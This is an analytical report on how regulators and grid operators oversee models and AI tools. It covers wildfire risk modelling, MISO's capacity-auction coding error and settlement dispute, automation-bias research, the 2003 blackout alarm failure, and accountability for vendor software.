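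Participants also wanted companies to record how they produced and used each output, and to check large investments more strictly than small ones. They warned that AI can amplify the effects of poor data. The finding most relevant to transformer B is that companies should oversee decisions as well as models. A company might validate the vendor's update and still have no procedure for reconsidering a replacement programme when the ranking changes.

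The findings are short and anonymous, and they omit how many companies took part and which uses they tested. They also don't define how good an explanation has to be, or whether it must cover changes between versions. Ofgem is considering the themes in its regular review of how it regulates AI.

### California's wildfire risk models

California has gone further than most places in making utilities justify spending with risk models. The state tightened its rules after Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) power lines started the November 2018 Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. Utilities must now file wildfire mitigation plans, which the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety reviews. The California Public Utilities Commission decides how much customers pay.

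As in the transformer ranking, the utility multiplies two estimates for each section of line: the chance that the line will start a fire and the damage that the fire would do. The utilities developed most of the ignition modeling themselves. PG&E, for example, trained statistical and machine learning models on past equipment failures and ignitions, and on data about trees, weather and equipment. To estimate damage, PG&E, Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric all used fire simulations from the vendor Technosylva. The simulations start fires at points along the lines under many sets of past weather conditions and estimate the area burned and the buildings affected. They use published equations for how fire spreads through different fuels, so they are closer to conventional engineering software than to machine learning.

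Under a settlement the commission adopted in 2018, third parties should be able to repeat a utility's calculations with the utility's own data and assumptions, allowing for some variation in the results. The last steps are the easiest to repeat, because anyone who has the ignition chance and consequence for each section can check the multiplication and ranking in a spreadsheet. Repeating the fire simulations requires the vendor's software and its detailed vegetation maps, and repeating the ignition model requires PG&E's training data. At least one outside team has examined PG&E's model closely, the consultancy E3, which PG&E hired to review it.

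State reviewers complained in 2021 that the utilities' modelling approaches were inconsistent, which made their plans hard to compare, and required the utilities to join a working group on modelling. The Mussey Grade Road Alliance, a residents' group from San Diego County, made more technical criticisms, including one about the length of the simulated fires. The utilities commonly simulated only the first eight hours, while some of California's largest fires spread for days. A short simulation can therefore underestimate the danger of a remote line from which a fire would take a day to reach a town. The utilities replied that errors in the weather and unknown firefighting efforts build up in longer simulations, and that eight hours was enough to compare locations. That defence is reasonable for comparing two similar lines but weaker for comparing a remote line with a suburban one.

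Another criticism was that strong wind both damages lines and spreads fire. If a model averages the two effects separately, it misses the days when they occur together. Suppose a line has a 0.01% chance of starting a fire on each of 350 calm days, with damage of $1m, and a 0.1% chance on each of 15 windy days, with damage of $500m. The expected damage is

350 × 0.0001 × $1m + 15 × 0.001 × $500m = $7.5m a year

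Averaged over the whole year, the line is expected to start 0.05 fires, and a fire on an average day would do $21.5m of damage. Multiplying those figures gives about $1.1m. The numbers are invented, but a utility could underestimate the risk sevenfold in this way even if its ignition model and fire simulation were both accurate.

The most expensive dispute was over what to do with the riskiest lines. PG&E wanted to bury about 2,000 miles of line between 2023 and 2026. Consumer advocates, including The Utility Reform Network, preferred insulated wire on the existing poles for much of it. PG&E argued that burial prevents about 98% of ignitions and insulated wire only about 65%, and that burial also reduces tree trimming and the need for safety shut-offs. But burial costs several times as much. If it costs $3m a mile and insulated wire costs $1m, then for $3m the company can remove 98% of the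 risk on one mile or 65% of the risk on three. Insulated wire removes about twice as much risk if the three miles are equally dangerous, but burial removes more if almost all the risk is on one of them. The choice therefore depends on how much riskier the model estimates the worst mile to be than the next two, and a model can rank lines well without measuring those gaps well.

An early proposed decision from the commission's judges would have allowed PG&E to bury only 200 miles of line and insulate 1,800. In November 2023 the commission approved 1,230 miles of burial and 778 of insulated wire. The commission could cut PG&E's request without anyone proving the model wrong, because it could accept the ranking of the lines and still dispute the cost of the remedy. A year earlier it had ordered utilities to express risks and benefits in dollars instead of abstract scores, which makes it easier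 to compare a remedy's cost with its benefits.

New model versions caused the same problem as with transformer B, but on a larger scale. PG&E introduced a third version of its model in 2022, when it was still working on projects it had chosen with the second. Burying a line takes years, so when a new version changes the ranking, a utility may have to choose between abandoning half-finished work and spending money on lines it no longer considers the most dangerous.

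A good ranking also has no effect if the company doesn't follow it. In April 2021 the commission placed PG&E under closer oversight because less than 5% of its enhanced tree clearing in 2020 was on the 20 power lines that its own model ranked as most dangerous. That was a failure of management, not of AI. The ignition models in the wider California dispute do use machine learning, but the arguments that had the largest effect on spending were about assumptions and remedies that people chose.

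### From a loss of load study to a capacity bill

Capacity spending starts with a different kind of model, in which planners simulate the power system many times with different weather and breakdowns and count the days when supply falls short. They adjust the amount of capacity until the count matches the target loss of load expectation. The target is one day in ten years for both PJM and its western neighbour, according to ReliabilityFirst, which monitors grid reliability in part of the United States.

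A tiny invented system shows how this works. It has three power plants of 100 MW, each with a 5% chance of being out of action on any day, and demand reaches 200 MW on 20 days a year. Supply falls short if at least two plants are out, which has a probability of

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

Over 20 days this gives 0.145 days a year, which is above the target of 0.1, so the planner has to add capacity. A fourth 100 MW plant would reduce the figure to about 0.01.

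Machine learning can affect this calculation through its inputs, above all the demand forecast. If the forecast peak rises from 200 to 210 MW, losing a single plant causes a shortfall, and the three-plant system would fall short on 2.9 days a year instead of 0.145. The jump is so large because the system has only three plants. The change is more gradual in a real system with hundreds, but an error of a few per cent in a forecast peak can still lead to billions of dollars in purchases.

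Loss of load studies also depend on data about plant outages. In *IMM Quarterly Report*, Patton (2025) told market participants that one company had failed to report data on its plant outages for several months, which may have affected the studies of the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO). David Patton leads Potomac Economics, the independent monitor of MISO's markets. MISO runs the transmission system and a power market in parts of 15 US states, from the Canadian border to Louisiana.

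Testimony in *Motion to Intervene and Request for Rehearing and Stay PIO Exhibits 81-100* describes a reform in which the MISO study that sets the capacity target also helps determine how much capacity each class of power plant is credited with. The study can therefore affect both how much capacity buyers need and how much each seller can offer.

MISO then buys capacity in an annual auction with a sloping demand curve. The curve values capacity above the target by how much reliability it adds, according to MISO's slides in Public Citizen's *Motion to Intervene and Request for Rehearing and Stay*. According to MISO (2025), the loss of load study produced an initial requirement of 135.2 gigawatts for summer 2025, and MISO bought 137.6 gigawatts at $666.50 per megawatt per day. At that price, the capacity was worth about $92m a day in total.

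Customers did not pay that whole bill, because about 90% of demand was protected from the auction price. The American Public Power Association explains that most suppliers in the region own enough capacity or buy it before the auction, and only the rest pay the auction price. How much of the auction cost reaches a household depends on its supplier's contracts and on state regulation of retail prices.

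### MISO's coding error

On 20 August 2025 MISO told a stakeholder meeting that the software behind its loss of load studies contained a coding error. *MISO to Adjust Settlement Statements for the 2025/26 Planning Resource Auction* (2025), a note from the law firm Husch Blackwell, dates the error to 2017, when MISO was preparing for the 2018/19 planning year. MISO's tariff, the rulebook that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves, required the calculation to use the hour of highest demand on each day, but the software used all hours.

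The difference matters because supply can fall short outside the peak hour. Suppose a ten-year simulation contains two shortfalls, one at 5 p.m. on a July day when demand is at its peak, and one at 8 p.m. on an August day when demand is slightly lower but solar output has disappeared. The tariff's method counts only the first, so the system meets the target of one day in ten years. The software counts both, so planners have to add capacity until only one remains. RTO Insider's *MISO Discloses $280M Error, Over-procurement in 2025/26 Capacity Auction* confirms that the error led MISO to buy more capacity than it intended in past auctions.

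The gap between the two methods probably grew over time. Patton's report shows that MISO's registered solar capacity rose by 44% in one year, and that the steepest evening increase in demand on other power plants came two hours later in 2025 than in 2023. In 2017, when MISO had much less solar power, more of the risk would have been in the peak hour.

This was conventional software, not AI, so the case doesn't show how often AI tools make mistakes. MISO could prove the error without expert judgement because the tariff had a written rule requiring daily peaks, and the program used all hours. If a learned model had set the requirement 2% too high, a critic would have had no such rule to cite.

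However, the rule did not help MISO find the error quickly. The error affected eight planning years, even though the method was public and the program could in principle be inspected line by line. A second team could have found it in the first year by calculating the requirement from the tariff's wording and the same inputs. An explanation of the program would have helped only if someone had compared it with the rule.

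Neither Husch Blackwell nor Utility Dive, which reported on the dispute in December 2025, identifies who wrote the faulty code or how it was discovered. MISO's published studies list SERVM, a commercial program from Astrapé Consulting, as their simulation tool. The fault could have been in the vendor's product, in its settings or in something MISO's staff had added, so it would be wrong to blame the vendor on this evidence.

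The error was much harder to correct fairly after eight years than others that MISO fixed sooner. RTO Insider's *FERC Accepts MISO's Pledge for Annual Capacity Ratio Calculation* describes an earlier calculation error that undervalued power sources. FERC approved the corrected ratio a day before MISO began accepting offers in the postponed auction, according to RTO Insider's *EL23-46*, so nobody had yet bought or sold at the wrong price. In September 2025, the market monitor spotted a problem with limits on power flows that had affected the market for eight days, and MISO repriced those days, according to Potomac Economics' *IMM Quarterly Report Fall 2025* (2025).

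### Who should bear the $280 million

MISO classed the mistake as a "continuing error", its tariff's term for software or other processes that repeatedly depart from its rules. It estimated the effect on the 2025/26 auction at $280m. This is the money that would move between buyers and sellers, based on each one's surplus or shortage of capacity, not the total that customers overpaid. MISO said the tariff allowed adjustments no more than one year back, so companies that overpaid in 2019 could not recover the money through an adjustment.

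Instead of rerunning the auction, MISO charged companies that had more capacity than they needed at the time of the auction and credited those that had too little. According to Utility Dive, a group of producers said in their complaint that the effective summer price fell 56% to $292.20 per megawatt per day in MISO's southern region, and 31% to $459.10 in the north. At those prices, a southern producer with 100 MW to spare would lose about $3.4m over the 92 days of summer. MISO says about 10% of its market participants are affected.

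Although his job is to watch for excessive prices, Patton argued that the original prices were efficient because they matched the reliability standard MISO aims for, one day in ten years. He thought the flaw was in the tariff, whose definition corresponds to a standard worse than one day in five years. RTO Insider's *MISO IMM* reports that he called the error unfortunate but stood by the prices. He accepted that the law might require the adjustments, but argued that they damage the market because companies had made decisions based on the information MISO published before the auction. Potomac Economics later asked FERC to reverse the adjustments. MISO has applied to change the tariff's definition to match the standard of one day in ten years.

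So the software broke the rule but may have come closer than the rule to what MISO wanted. The case is awkward for anyone who judges a model only by whether it follows its specification. The rule still mattered, because buyers and sellers were entitled to expect MISO to apply the FERC-approved tariff, which did not include Patton's preferred method.

Pelican Power, which sells the output of about 3,415 MW of capacity in Louisiana and Texas, complained to FERC on 14 November 2025. The Coalition of Midwest Power Producers and two companies, JERA Nex Americas and Rainbow Energy Center, followed about two weeks later. They argued that MISO was in effect setting prices retroactively and that the uncertainty would discourage investment in power plants. They said this breached the filed rate doctrine, which requires companies to charge the rates on file with the regulator. In a case about PJM, Chief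 Judge Chagares of the federal Third Circuit appeals court said the doctrine "forbids retroactive rates".

MISO used the same doctrine to argue the opposite. The filed tariff includes both the daily-peak rule and the duty to correct continuing errors, so in MISO's view it had to make the adjustments "however harsh" they were. The two sides disagree about whether the filed rate is the price the auction produced or the rules that should have produced it. Cooperative Energy, a power cooperative in Mississippi, supported Pelican. The Illinois attorney general's office, a group of large customers and a municipal power agency in Mississippi opposed the complaint.

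The PJM case, which also involved no AI, shows that correcting a capacity price can go wrong in the other direction. PJM had overestimated how much capacity part of the Delmarva Peninsula needed for 2024/25, and it lowered the requirement while the auction was under way. The Third Circuit ruled that this change was retroactive, and PJM ran the auction again with the inflated requirement. Foley & Lardner's *D.C. Circuit Finds FERC Erred in Declining to Consider Section 206 Relief* puts the extra cost at $182.8m for just under 2% more capacity.

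Customers asked FERC to restore the cheaper result under section 206 of the Federal Power Act, which lets it change rates that are unjust and unreasonable. FERC refused in 2024 because it thought the Third Circuit's ruling prevented it from doing so. Bloomberg Law's *FERC Capacity Auction Orders for Energy Prices Slashed on Appeal* (2026) reports that on 13 January 2026 another federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, held that the ruling was not a "sound basis for FERC to deny relief". According to Troutman Energy Report's *D.C. Circuit Confirms FERC's Section 206 Authority to Reprice PJM Capacity Auctions* (2026), the decision confirms that FERC can reprice past auctions. The decision weakens any claim that an auction price is final once published, but it doesn't settle whether MISO could make its own adjustments under its tariff.

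No FERC ruling on the MISO complaints has come to light. RTO Insider's *Pelican Power*, a page of headlines up to April 2026, lists both complaints but no decision. FERC's list of MISO orders up to 18 June doesn't show one either, although that list is incomplete. Unless FERC has ruled since, the companies that traded capacity for summer 2025 still don't know which price will stand.

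## How operators come to trust a tool too much or too little

MISO's coding error lasted through eight planning years. No source explains why nobody caught it sooner, but people commonly check a system less once it seems to work. Psychologists studied this in aircraft cockpits long before grid operators began buying AI.

Automation bias covers two kinds of error. An error of commission means following wrong advice, as when an engineer accepts a recommendation of 931 MW of reserve even though the wind forecast on the next screen shows a storm. An error of omission means missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, such as a failing transformer that an alarm tool left out of its summary.

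Complacency means checking less than the risk justifies. It may do no harm for months, as long as the unchecked recommendations are right. Loss of skill affects even engineers who do check. An engineer who no longer prepares schedules may not recognise a bad one, and may struggle to prepare one by hand when the tool is down.

A reminder to check every recommendation can prevent errors of commission, but it doesn't help when the tool misses a problem and makes no recommendation. Alberdi et al. (2009), who studied alerting systems in health care, warn that the word "over-reliance" can mislead managers, who tend to respond with training or new procedures that don't address every cause.

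### Why staff stop checking

When a tool has been right in 300 comparable cases, staff can sensibly check it less. They begin to trust it too much when they rely on it just as heavily in a kind of storm where it has been used only twice.

Checking also takes time. Suppose a proper check takes £40 worth of an engineer's time and a wrong recommendation costs £2,000 on average. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, a check saves £20 on average, which is less than the £40 it costs, so it makes sense to skip it on an ordinary day.

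Time pressure makes it harder for operators to check a tool's output when the grid is in trouble. For the master's thesis *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) observed eight operators at TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator. In quiet periods they compared forecasts with market prices, weather and maintenance plans. When a line was overloaded, they sometimes watched only the bar charts of line loads. The pressure is likely to grow. In *Global Power System Transformation Research Topic 3*, a report on Australian control rooms, Kelly (2024) expects the amount of data to rise while staff numbers stay about the same and experienced people leave.

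Failures can also be too rare for staff to stay alert to them. An engineer who handles ten recommendations a shift, from a tool that is wrong once in 1,000, meets a wrong one about every 100 shifts. A more reliable tool is usually still better. If a tool makes 100 errors and staff catch half, 50 get through, while a tool that makes 10 errors lets through only 10 even if staff catch none. The better tool does more harm overall only if each of its errors is more than five times as harmful, which is possible if they all occur in storms.

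Finally, operators may have no independent way to check a tool's answer. TenneT's GridOptions, an AI tool that suggests ways to relieve overloaded lines, takes its data from the forecasting software that operators already use. If the two agree, that is weak evidence that the forecast is right.

### How many errors a 5% check finds

Suppose a tool makes 10,000 recommendations and 1% of them, or 100, are wrong. If staff check a random 5%, their 500 checks will include about 5 of the wrong recommendations and leave about 95 unexamined. The other 495 or so checks will confirm that the tool was right, which makes checking look like a waste of time.

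Suppose staff aim the same 500 checks at unusual cases, such as record temperatures, missing data, or a recommendation far from the previous day's. If those cases contain 40 of the errors, 60 errors go unchecked instead of 95. Each check has an 8% chance of finding an error, so it saves £160 on average, four times its cost.

Aimed checks miss errors that look ordinary, like a solar forecast made from a frozen satellite image. They also don't show how often the tool is wrong in normal conditions. The operator could keep 100 of the 500 checks random. The 400 aimed checks would then find about 32 errors. The random ones would find less than one on average, so staff would need many rounds of random checks to learn much from them.

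None of these checks finds errors of omission. To find those, staff have to examine a sample of periods in which the tool flagged nothing.

### Experiments with students, pilots and doctors

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students did a simplified flying task. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed a button when a gauge or their position on a map required it. Half had a computer aid that signalled when to respond. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

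The task included 100 events. The aid gave a correct prompt for 88, no prompt for 6 and a wrong instruction for 6.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 with no prompt | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, of the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

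The aid improved overall performance but caused errors that students without it hardly ever made. It added about 11 correct responses on the routine events and lost about 6 on the other 12 events. On those figures, the aid is worth having unless a mistake on one of those 12 events does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a routine mistake, and on a grid, missing a storm does far more harm than that.

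The students underestimated the aid, thinking it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, yet many still followed it when it contradicted instruments they knew were perfect. How much staff say they trust a tool may therefore be a poor guide to how they use it. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for a task made more errors of both kinds.

Engineers might be more careful than the students, who had no career or power system at stake. But the students also had a perfect instrument on the same screen, and a control room has no such instrument for tomorrow's solar output. If engineers followed wrong advice as often as the students did, they would reject only about 14 of every 40 wrong recommendations that well-aimed checks covered.

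Professionals make the same mistakes. Nearly all the airline pilots in a simulator test shut down an engine after a false fire message, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire, and the pilots later said that the message alone would not justify a shutdown. Wrong suggestions from a decision aid have also made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

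In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research and found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not cure it. Much of the evidence comes from aviation, but control room engineers often do several things at once, so the research probably applies to them.

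*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan received six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, against 84.9% for the others. The doctors could consult other sources and ignore the advice, much as an engineer can. But the advice given to the first group was wrong on half of the cases, an error rate far higher than a control room would accept.

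In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, researchers tested whether more automation makes these problems worse. For each experiment, they ranked the versions of a system from least to most automated and compared that order with the order of people's performance. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two orders match, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

| What the researchers compared with the degree of automation | Average tau |
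|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | −0.34 |
| Awareness of what the system was doing | −0.29 |
| Workload | −0.24 |

More automation helped in normal conditions and hurt performance when it failed. The workload result fell just short of statistical significance. The −0.34 is a tau, which compares only rank order, so it doesn't show how much worse people performed. The harm seemed most likely when a system went from analysing information to choosing an action. A solar forecast only analyses information, but NESO's planned scheduling adviser would choose actions to recommend, so it needs more testing of what staff do when it is wrong.

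Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they regard as fundamentally different from simple systems. A control room has teams, procedures and dozens of other screens, any of which could help correct an error or spread it. Their objection is a good reason to test a tool with the engineers who will use it, but not to assume that those engineers will trust it the right amount.

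### When an explanation makes matters worse

Explanations can make staff more likely to accept wrong advice, although buyers often hope they will help staff to reject it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people recruited online judged reviews and answered law school admission questions with AI advice. They were more likely to accept the advice when it came with an explanation, whether or not the advice was right.

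Clinicians did little better in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), which tested 457 of them on descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, their diagnoses were right 73% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered that by 11.3 percentage points. When the researchers added images showing what the model had relied on, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the level without AI, so the images did not reliably help clinicians notice the bias.

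*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) describes five experiments, with 731 participants, in which a simulated AI suggested the way out of a maze. People followed wrong suggestions less often when the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggestion much easier to check. Explanations made little difference in easy mazes, where people could check the answer quickly anyway.

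This suggests judging a control-room explanation by whether it helps engineers find a wrong answer faster. If a tool recommends starting a plant because a named line is near its limit, an engineer can check the load on that line. A list of Shapley credits gives the engineer much less to check. As the reserve example showed, the credits can look normal when every recommendation is too high, so they might make an engineer trust the inflated figure more.

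### What TenneT's operators do

Koster gives an unusually detailed account of operators checking a forecast. The load on part of TenneT's regional network rose to 110% of the limit that keeps it secure if a component fails. The operator opened the forecast, which showed no such problem. When the load reached 120%, he simulated two ways of rerouting the power, but neither worked. He then isolated a section of the grid, which removed the overload but left that section without a backup. He also asked two producers to cut their output enough to remove a 50 MW surplus.

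He found only then that the cause was a plant producing 70 MW after declaring an output of zero. The fault was in the declared schedule, so this case is not evidence about AI. But GridOptions would have used the same wrong data, and its suggestions could have looked sound.

The operators Koster observed routinely checked their forecasts against other systems rather than trusting them too much. The forecasts ran only every one to three hours, gave no reasons and often disagreed with live readings. Operators also felt they had to verify an output because they would be responsible for the decision. A better forecast would save much of the considerable time they spent checking, but it might also weaken the habit. Koster watched one control room for two half-shifts, too short a period to see such a change.

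*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it. All eight completed the test's 11 steps, and their average trust was 69.2 out of 100. Three of them also rated the workload at zero and the ease of use at 91.7 out of 100. The test included no poor advice, so it could not show whether the operators would reject such advice. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the results might differ in a more stressful situation.

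GridOptions shows several strategies side by side instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues argue in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that showing evidence for and against each option reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. This is plausible, because comparing options makes operators use their own judgement, but the TenneT test did not measure it. The framework comes from AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for electricity, rail and air traffic networks. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, the project's evaluation plan has 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. The plan includes simulated failures and cyberattacks, and measures of trust and workload. Similar tests in which the tool gives wrong advice would fill the largest gap in the evidence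 on grid operators.

### The silent alarm of August 2003

The best documented case of grid staff missing problems that a system did not flag involved conventional software, not AI. CRN reported in *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure* that FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, ran its control room on General Electric's XA/21. Part of XA/21 alerted staff when equipment failed or went outside its limits.

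On 14 August 2003 that part stopped working and gave no sign that it had. NERC, which then set voluntary reliability standards for North American grids, reported in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) that operators received no new alarms after 14:14. The main alarm server failed at 14:41 and its backup at 14:54, according to IT World Canada. At 15:05 the first of three high-voltage lines failed after touching a tree, and no alarm sounded. General Electric later traced the fault to two processes that could change the same data at once, which sent the alarm program into an endless loop.

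The operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy. The Register (2004), citing the official report, says they even discounted phone calls warning that conditions were getting worse. More than 90 minutes passed before they began to suspect the alarm system.

A simple calculation shows how much the silence could have told them. Suppose a working system produces six routine alarms an hour at random times. The chance of none in 90 minutes is

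e^(−6 × 1.5) = e^(−9), or about 0.012%

Even if staff had at first put the chance of a failed alarm system at only 1 in 10,000, they should have raised it to about 45% after 90 minutes of silence. Software can detect such a failure more easily than busy people. An alarm system can send a test signal every minute, and a separate program can warn staff if the signal stops.

The alarm failure was only one cause. *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, by the joint US-Canadian task force, found that FirstEnergy did not routinely use an effective analysis of what would happen if another line or plant failed, and lacked procedures to keep operators aware of whether their monitoring tools were working. The company had also let trees grow too close to its lines. At MISO, which was supposed to watch over reliability in the region, an engineer had turned off the automatic trigger of a monitoring tool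 to do a manual check, then gone to lunch and forgotten to turn it back on.

The task force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout in the United States* (2004) was especially critical of FirstEnergy. The company could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. Instead the failures spread to eight states and Ontario, and some estimates put the cost at $6 billion or more, according to the paper's earlier article *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

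The case shows that experienced staff can believe the grid is quiet when their tool has failed, even when people phone to tell them otherwise, though it doesn't show how often AI tools fail. An AI tool that groups alarms could also fail in a way that is harder to notice, by sending most alarms but leaving out the important one. A test signal sent every minute would not reveal this failure, because the signal would still arrive.

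### Ignoring good advice

Trusting a tool too little also costs money. In the earlier reserve example, the correct recommendation was 1,163 MW at £10 per MW for an hour. If staff distrust the tool and always add 200 MW, the extra reserve costs £2,000 an hour and lowers the average cost of shortfalls by about £1,200, so customers lose about £800 an hour, or £7 million a year. They lost more from the tool that underestimated the errors, but no shortfall or inquiry would draw attention to this loss.

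People often lose confidence in a tool after they see it fail. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched a statistical forecast make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it do better than a human forecaster. In later experiments, people were more willing to use an imperfect forecast if they could adjust it slightly. Operators may likewise be more willing to use the Smith Institute's reserve model because they can adjust its risk setting.

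False alarms can also lead operators to trust a tool too little. Suppose serious overloads threaten in 50 of 10,000 hours. A tool warns of 45 of them but also gives false warnings in 5% of the other hours, or about 498 times, so only 8% of its warnings are real. Staff who ignore every warning will be right 92% of the time but miss 45 chances to act. A stricter version catches only 30 overloads but gives false warnings in just 0.5% of the other hours. It gives about 80 warnings in total, of which 38% are real. If staff take these warnings seriously but ignore the first tool's, the stricter version prevents more overloads.

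*Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) describes a competition in which AI agents ran a simulated grid and had to warn a human operator in advance when they had low confidence in their own actions. Each warning used up part of a limited attention budget, so an agent could not rely on warning all the time. The agents mostly used rule-based alarms, and the organisers thought the warnings could be made more credible. The competition modelled human attention with a formula, so its results don't show how real operators would respond.

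An operator can find out whether its engineers trust a tool too much or too little by recording each recommendation, what the engineer did and what happened. Engineers trust the tool too little if their changes usually make the result worse, and too much if they almost never change its recommendations even though it is often wrong on unusual days. An average across all days can hide both problems at once, so the operator has to look at ordinary and unusual days separately.

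### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it helps with | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the advice | Following wrong advice | Takes time, so it suits schedules and investments better than instructions due in seconds |
| Showing uncertainty | Overtrust on difficult days, undertrust on easy ones | The tool's estimate of its own uncertainty can also be wrong |
| Practising with failures | Complacency and following wrong advice | Staff may learn to spot only the failures they practised |
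| Regular work by hand | Loss of skill | Results may be less efficient on those days |

Simple reminders to check a tool's output have done poorly. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid made no difference to the number of errors. Adding a second person made no difference either, though that person was also busy with arithmetic. Telling students that they must verify instructions had no clear effect. Explaining automation bias and how to avoid it lowered the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of 6, but had no effect on errors of omission. A control room that relies on a warning label and a second signature may therefore be much less protected than it appears.

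Asking people to decide first has better support. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting AI advice, with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations alone did, but people liked them least. Control room staff may dislike them too, especially on a busy shift. NESO could try the approach with little extra work while it runs Volta's tools alongside staff, who have to prepare their own schedules anyway. An engineer who had already written down 1,200 MW would then have a reason to question a recommendation of 931 MW.

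An uncertainty range is most useful if it changes what staff do. A forecast of 6,000 MW with a range of 5,800 to 6,200 needs less attention than the same forecast with a range of 4,500 to 7,000, and an operator can require staff to check any forecast whose range exceeds a set width. But if the tool's satellite image is frozen, the range may be narrow and wrong, so the operator still needs some checks that don't depend on the tool.

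In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained engineering students to run a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Students who met wrong diagnoses in training later checked the aid more thoroughly than students who had only heard that it could fail. Some still followed a wrong diagnosis. A control room can run the same kind of exercise in its training simulator, with a forecast that is too low before a storm, an alarm tool that leaves out one event, and some recommendations that are surprising but correct. Without the correct recommendations, staff might learn only to distrust the tool.

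In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) draw on cases from driving, aviation and air defence and recommend changes to design and organisational processes as well as training. For a grid operator, that includes giving engineers enough time to check a tool's recommendations and not criticising someone who delays acting on one for a good reason.

Exercises in which the tool gives wrong advice don't preserve all the skills staff need when it is unavailable. Staff at RTE, the French transmission operator, consider over-reliance and loss of skill among the most damaging risks for control rooms. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) recommend regular training and manual problem-solving, because operators who rely on persuasive recommendations could gradually lose their detailed knowledge of their part of the grid.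 This is a design paper and does not measure loss of skill.

The most direct recent measurement comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres began using it. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so other changes, such as in patients or workload, may explain part of the fall.

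Control room staff could get far less manual practice than those doctors. If a scheduling tool fails on five days a year and ten engineers share the work, each will prepare a schedule by hand about once every two years. If each engineer instead prepares one a month, the control room gets 120 a year. This practice keeps up the engineers' skills, and comparing their schedules with the tool's for the same days gives the operator regular independent checks of the tool.

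## Who answers when a bought tool is wrong

Engineers who still prepare schedules by hand will catch some of a tool's mistakes. When they miss one, customers, regulators and perhaps a court will want somebody to answer for it.

In a widely used account, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A vendor that publishes its average error every year isn't accountable to its readers in this sense, because they can't question or penalise it.

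A forum can be a manager, a regulator, a court, a parliament or a professional body, and one actor may answer to several. For example, Ofgem's *End-scheme assessment of NESO's Business Plan 3 performance* judges how the British system operator did in 2025 to 2026. A court hearing a claim about a power cut in that year would ask different questions.

### A 400 MW error

Suppose a vendor hosts a demand forecast for a system operator and installs a new version on Thursday night without telling the operator. On Friday evening the forecast for one region is 400 MW too low, so the operator has scheduled too little generation there. For three hours it buys 400 MW at £500 per megawatt-hour more than planned generation would have cost, which adds £600,000. The extra power flowing into the region overloads a line, and 20,000 homes lose power for two hours. If each home would have used one kilowatt,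 customers go without 40 megawatt-hours. At an invented value of £10,000 per megawatt-hour, they lose £400,000, or £20 per home, which brings the total to £1 million.

In Bovens's terms, the engineer answers to a manager, the operator to its regulator, the regulator to Parliament, and the vendor to the operator under their contract. The vendor's update started the trouble, but the vendor does not answer to the regulator or to the people in the 20,000 homes. They can reach the vendor only through the operator, which may be unable to explain what the update changed.

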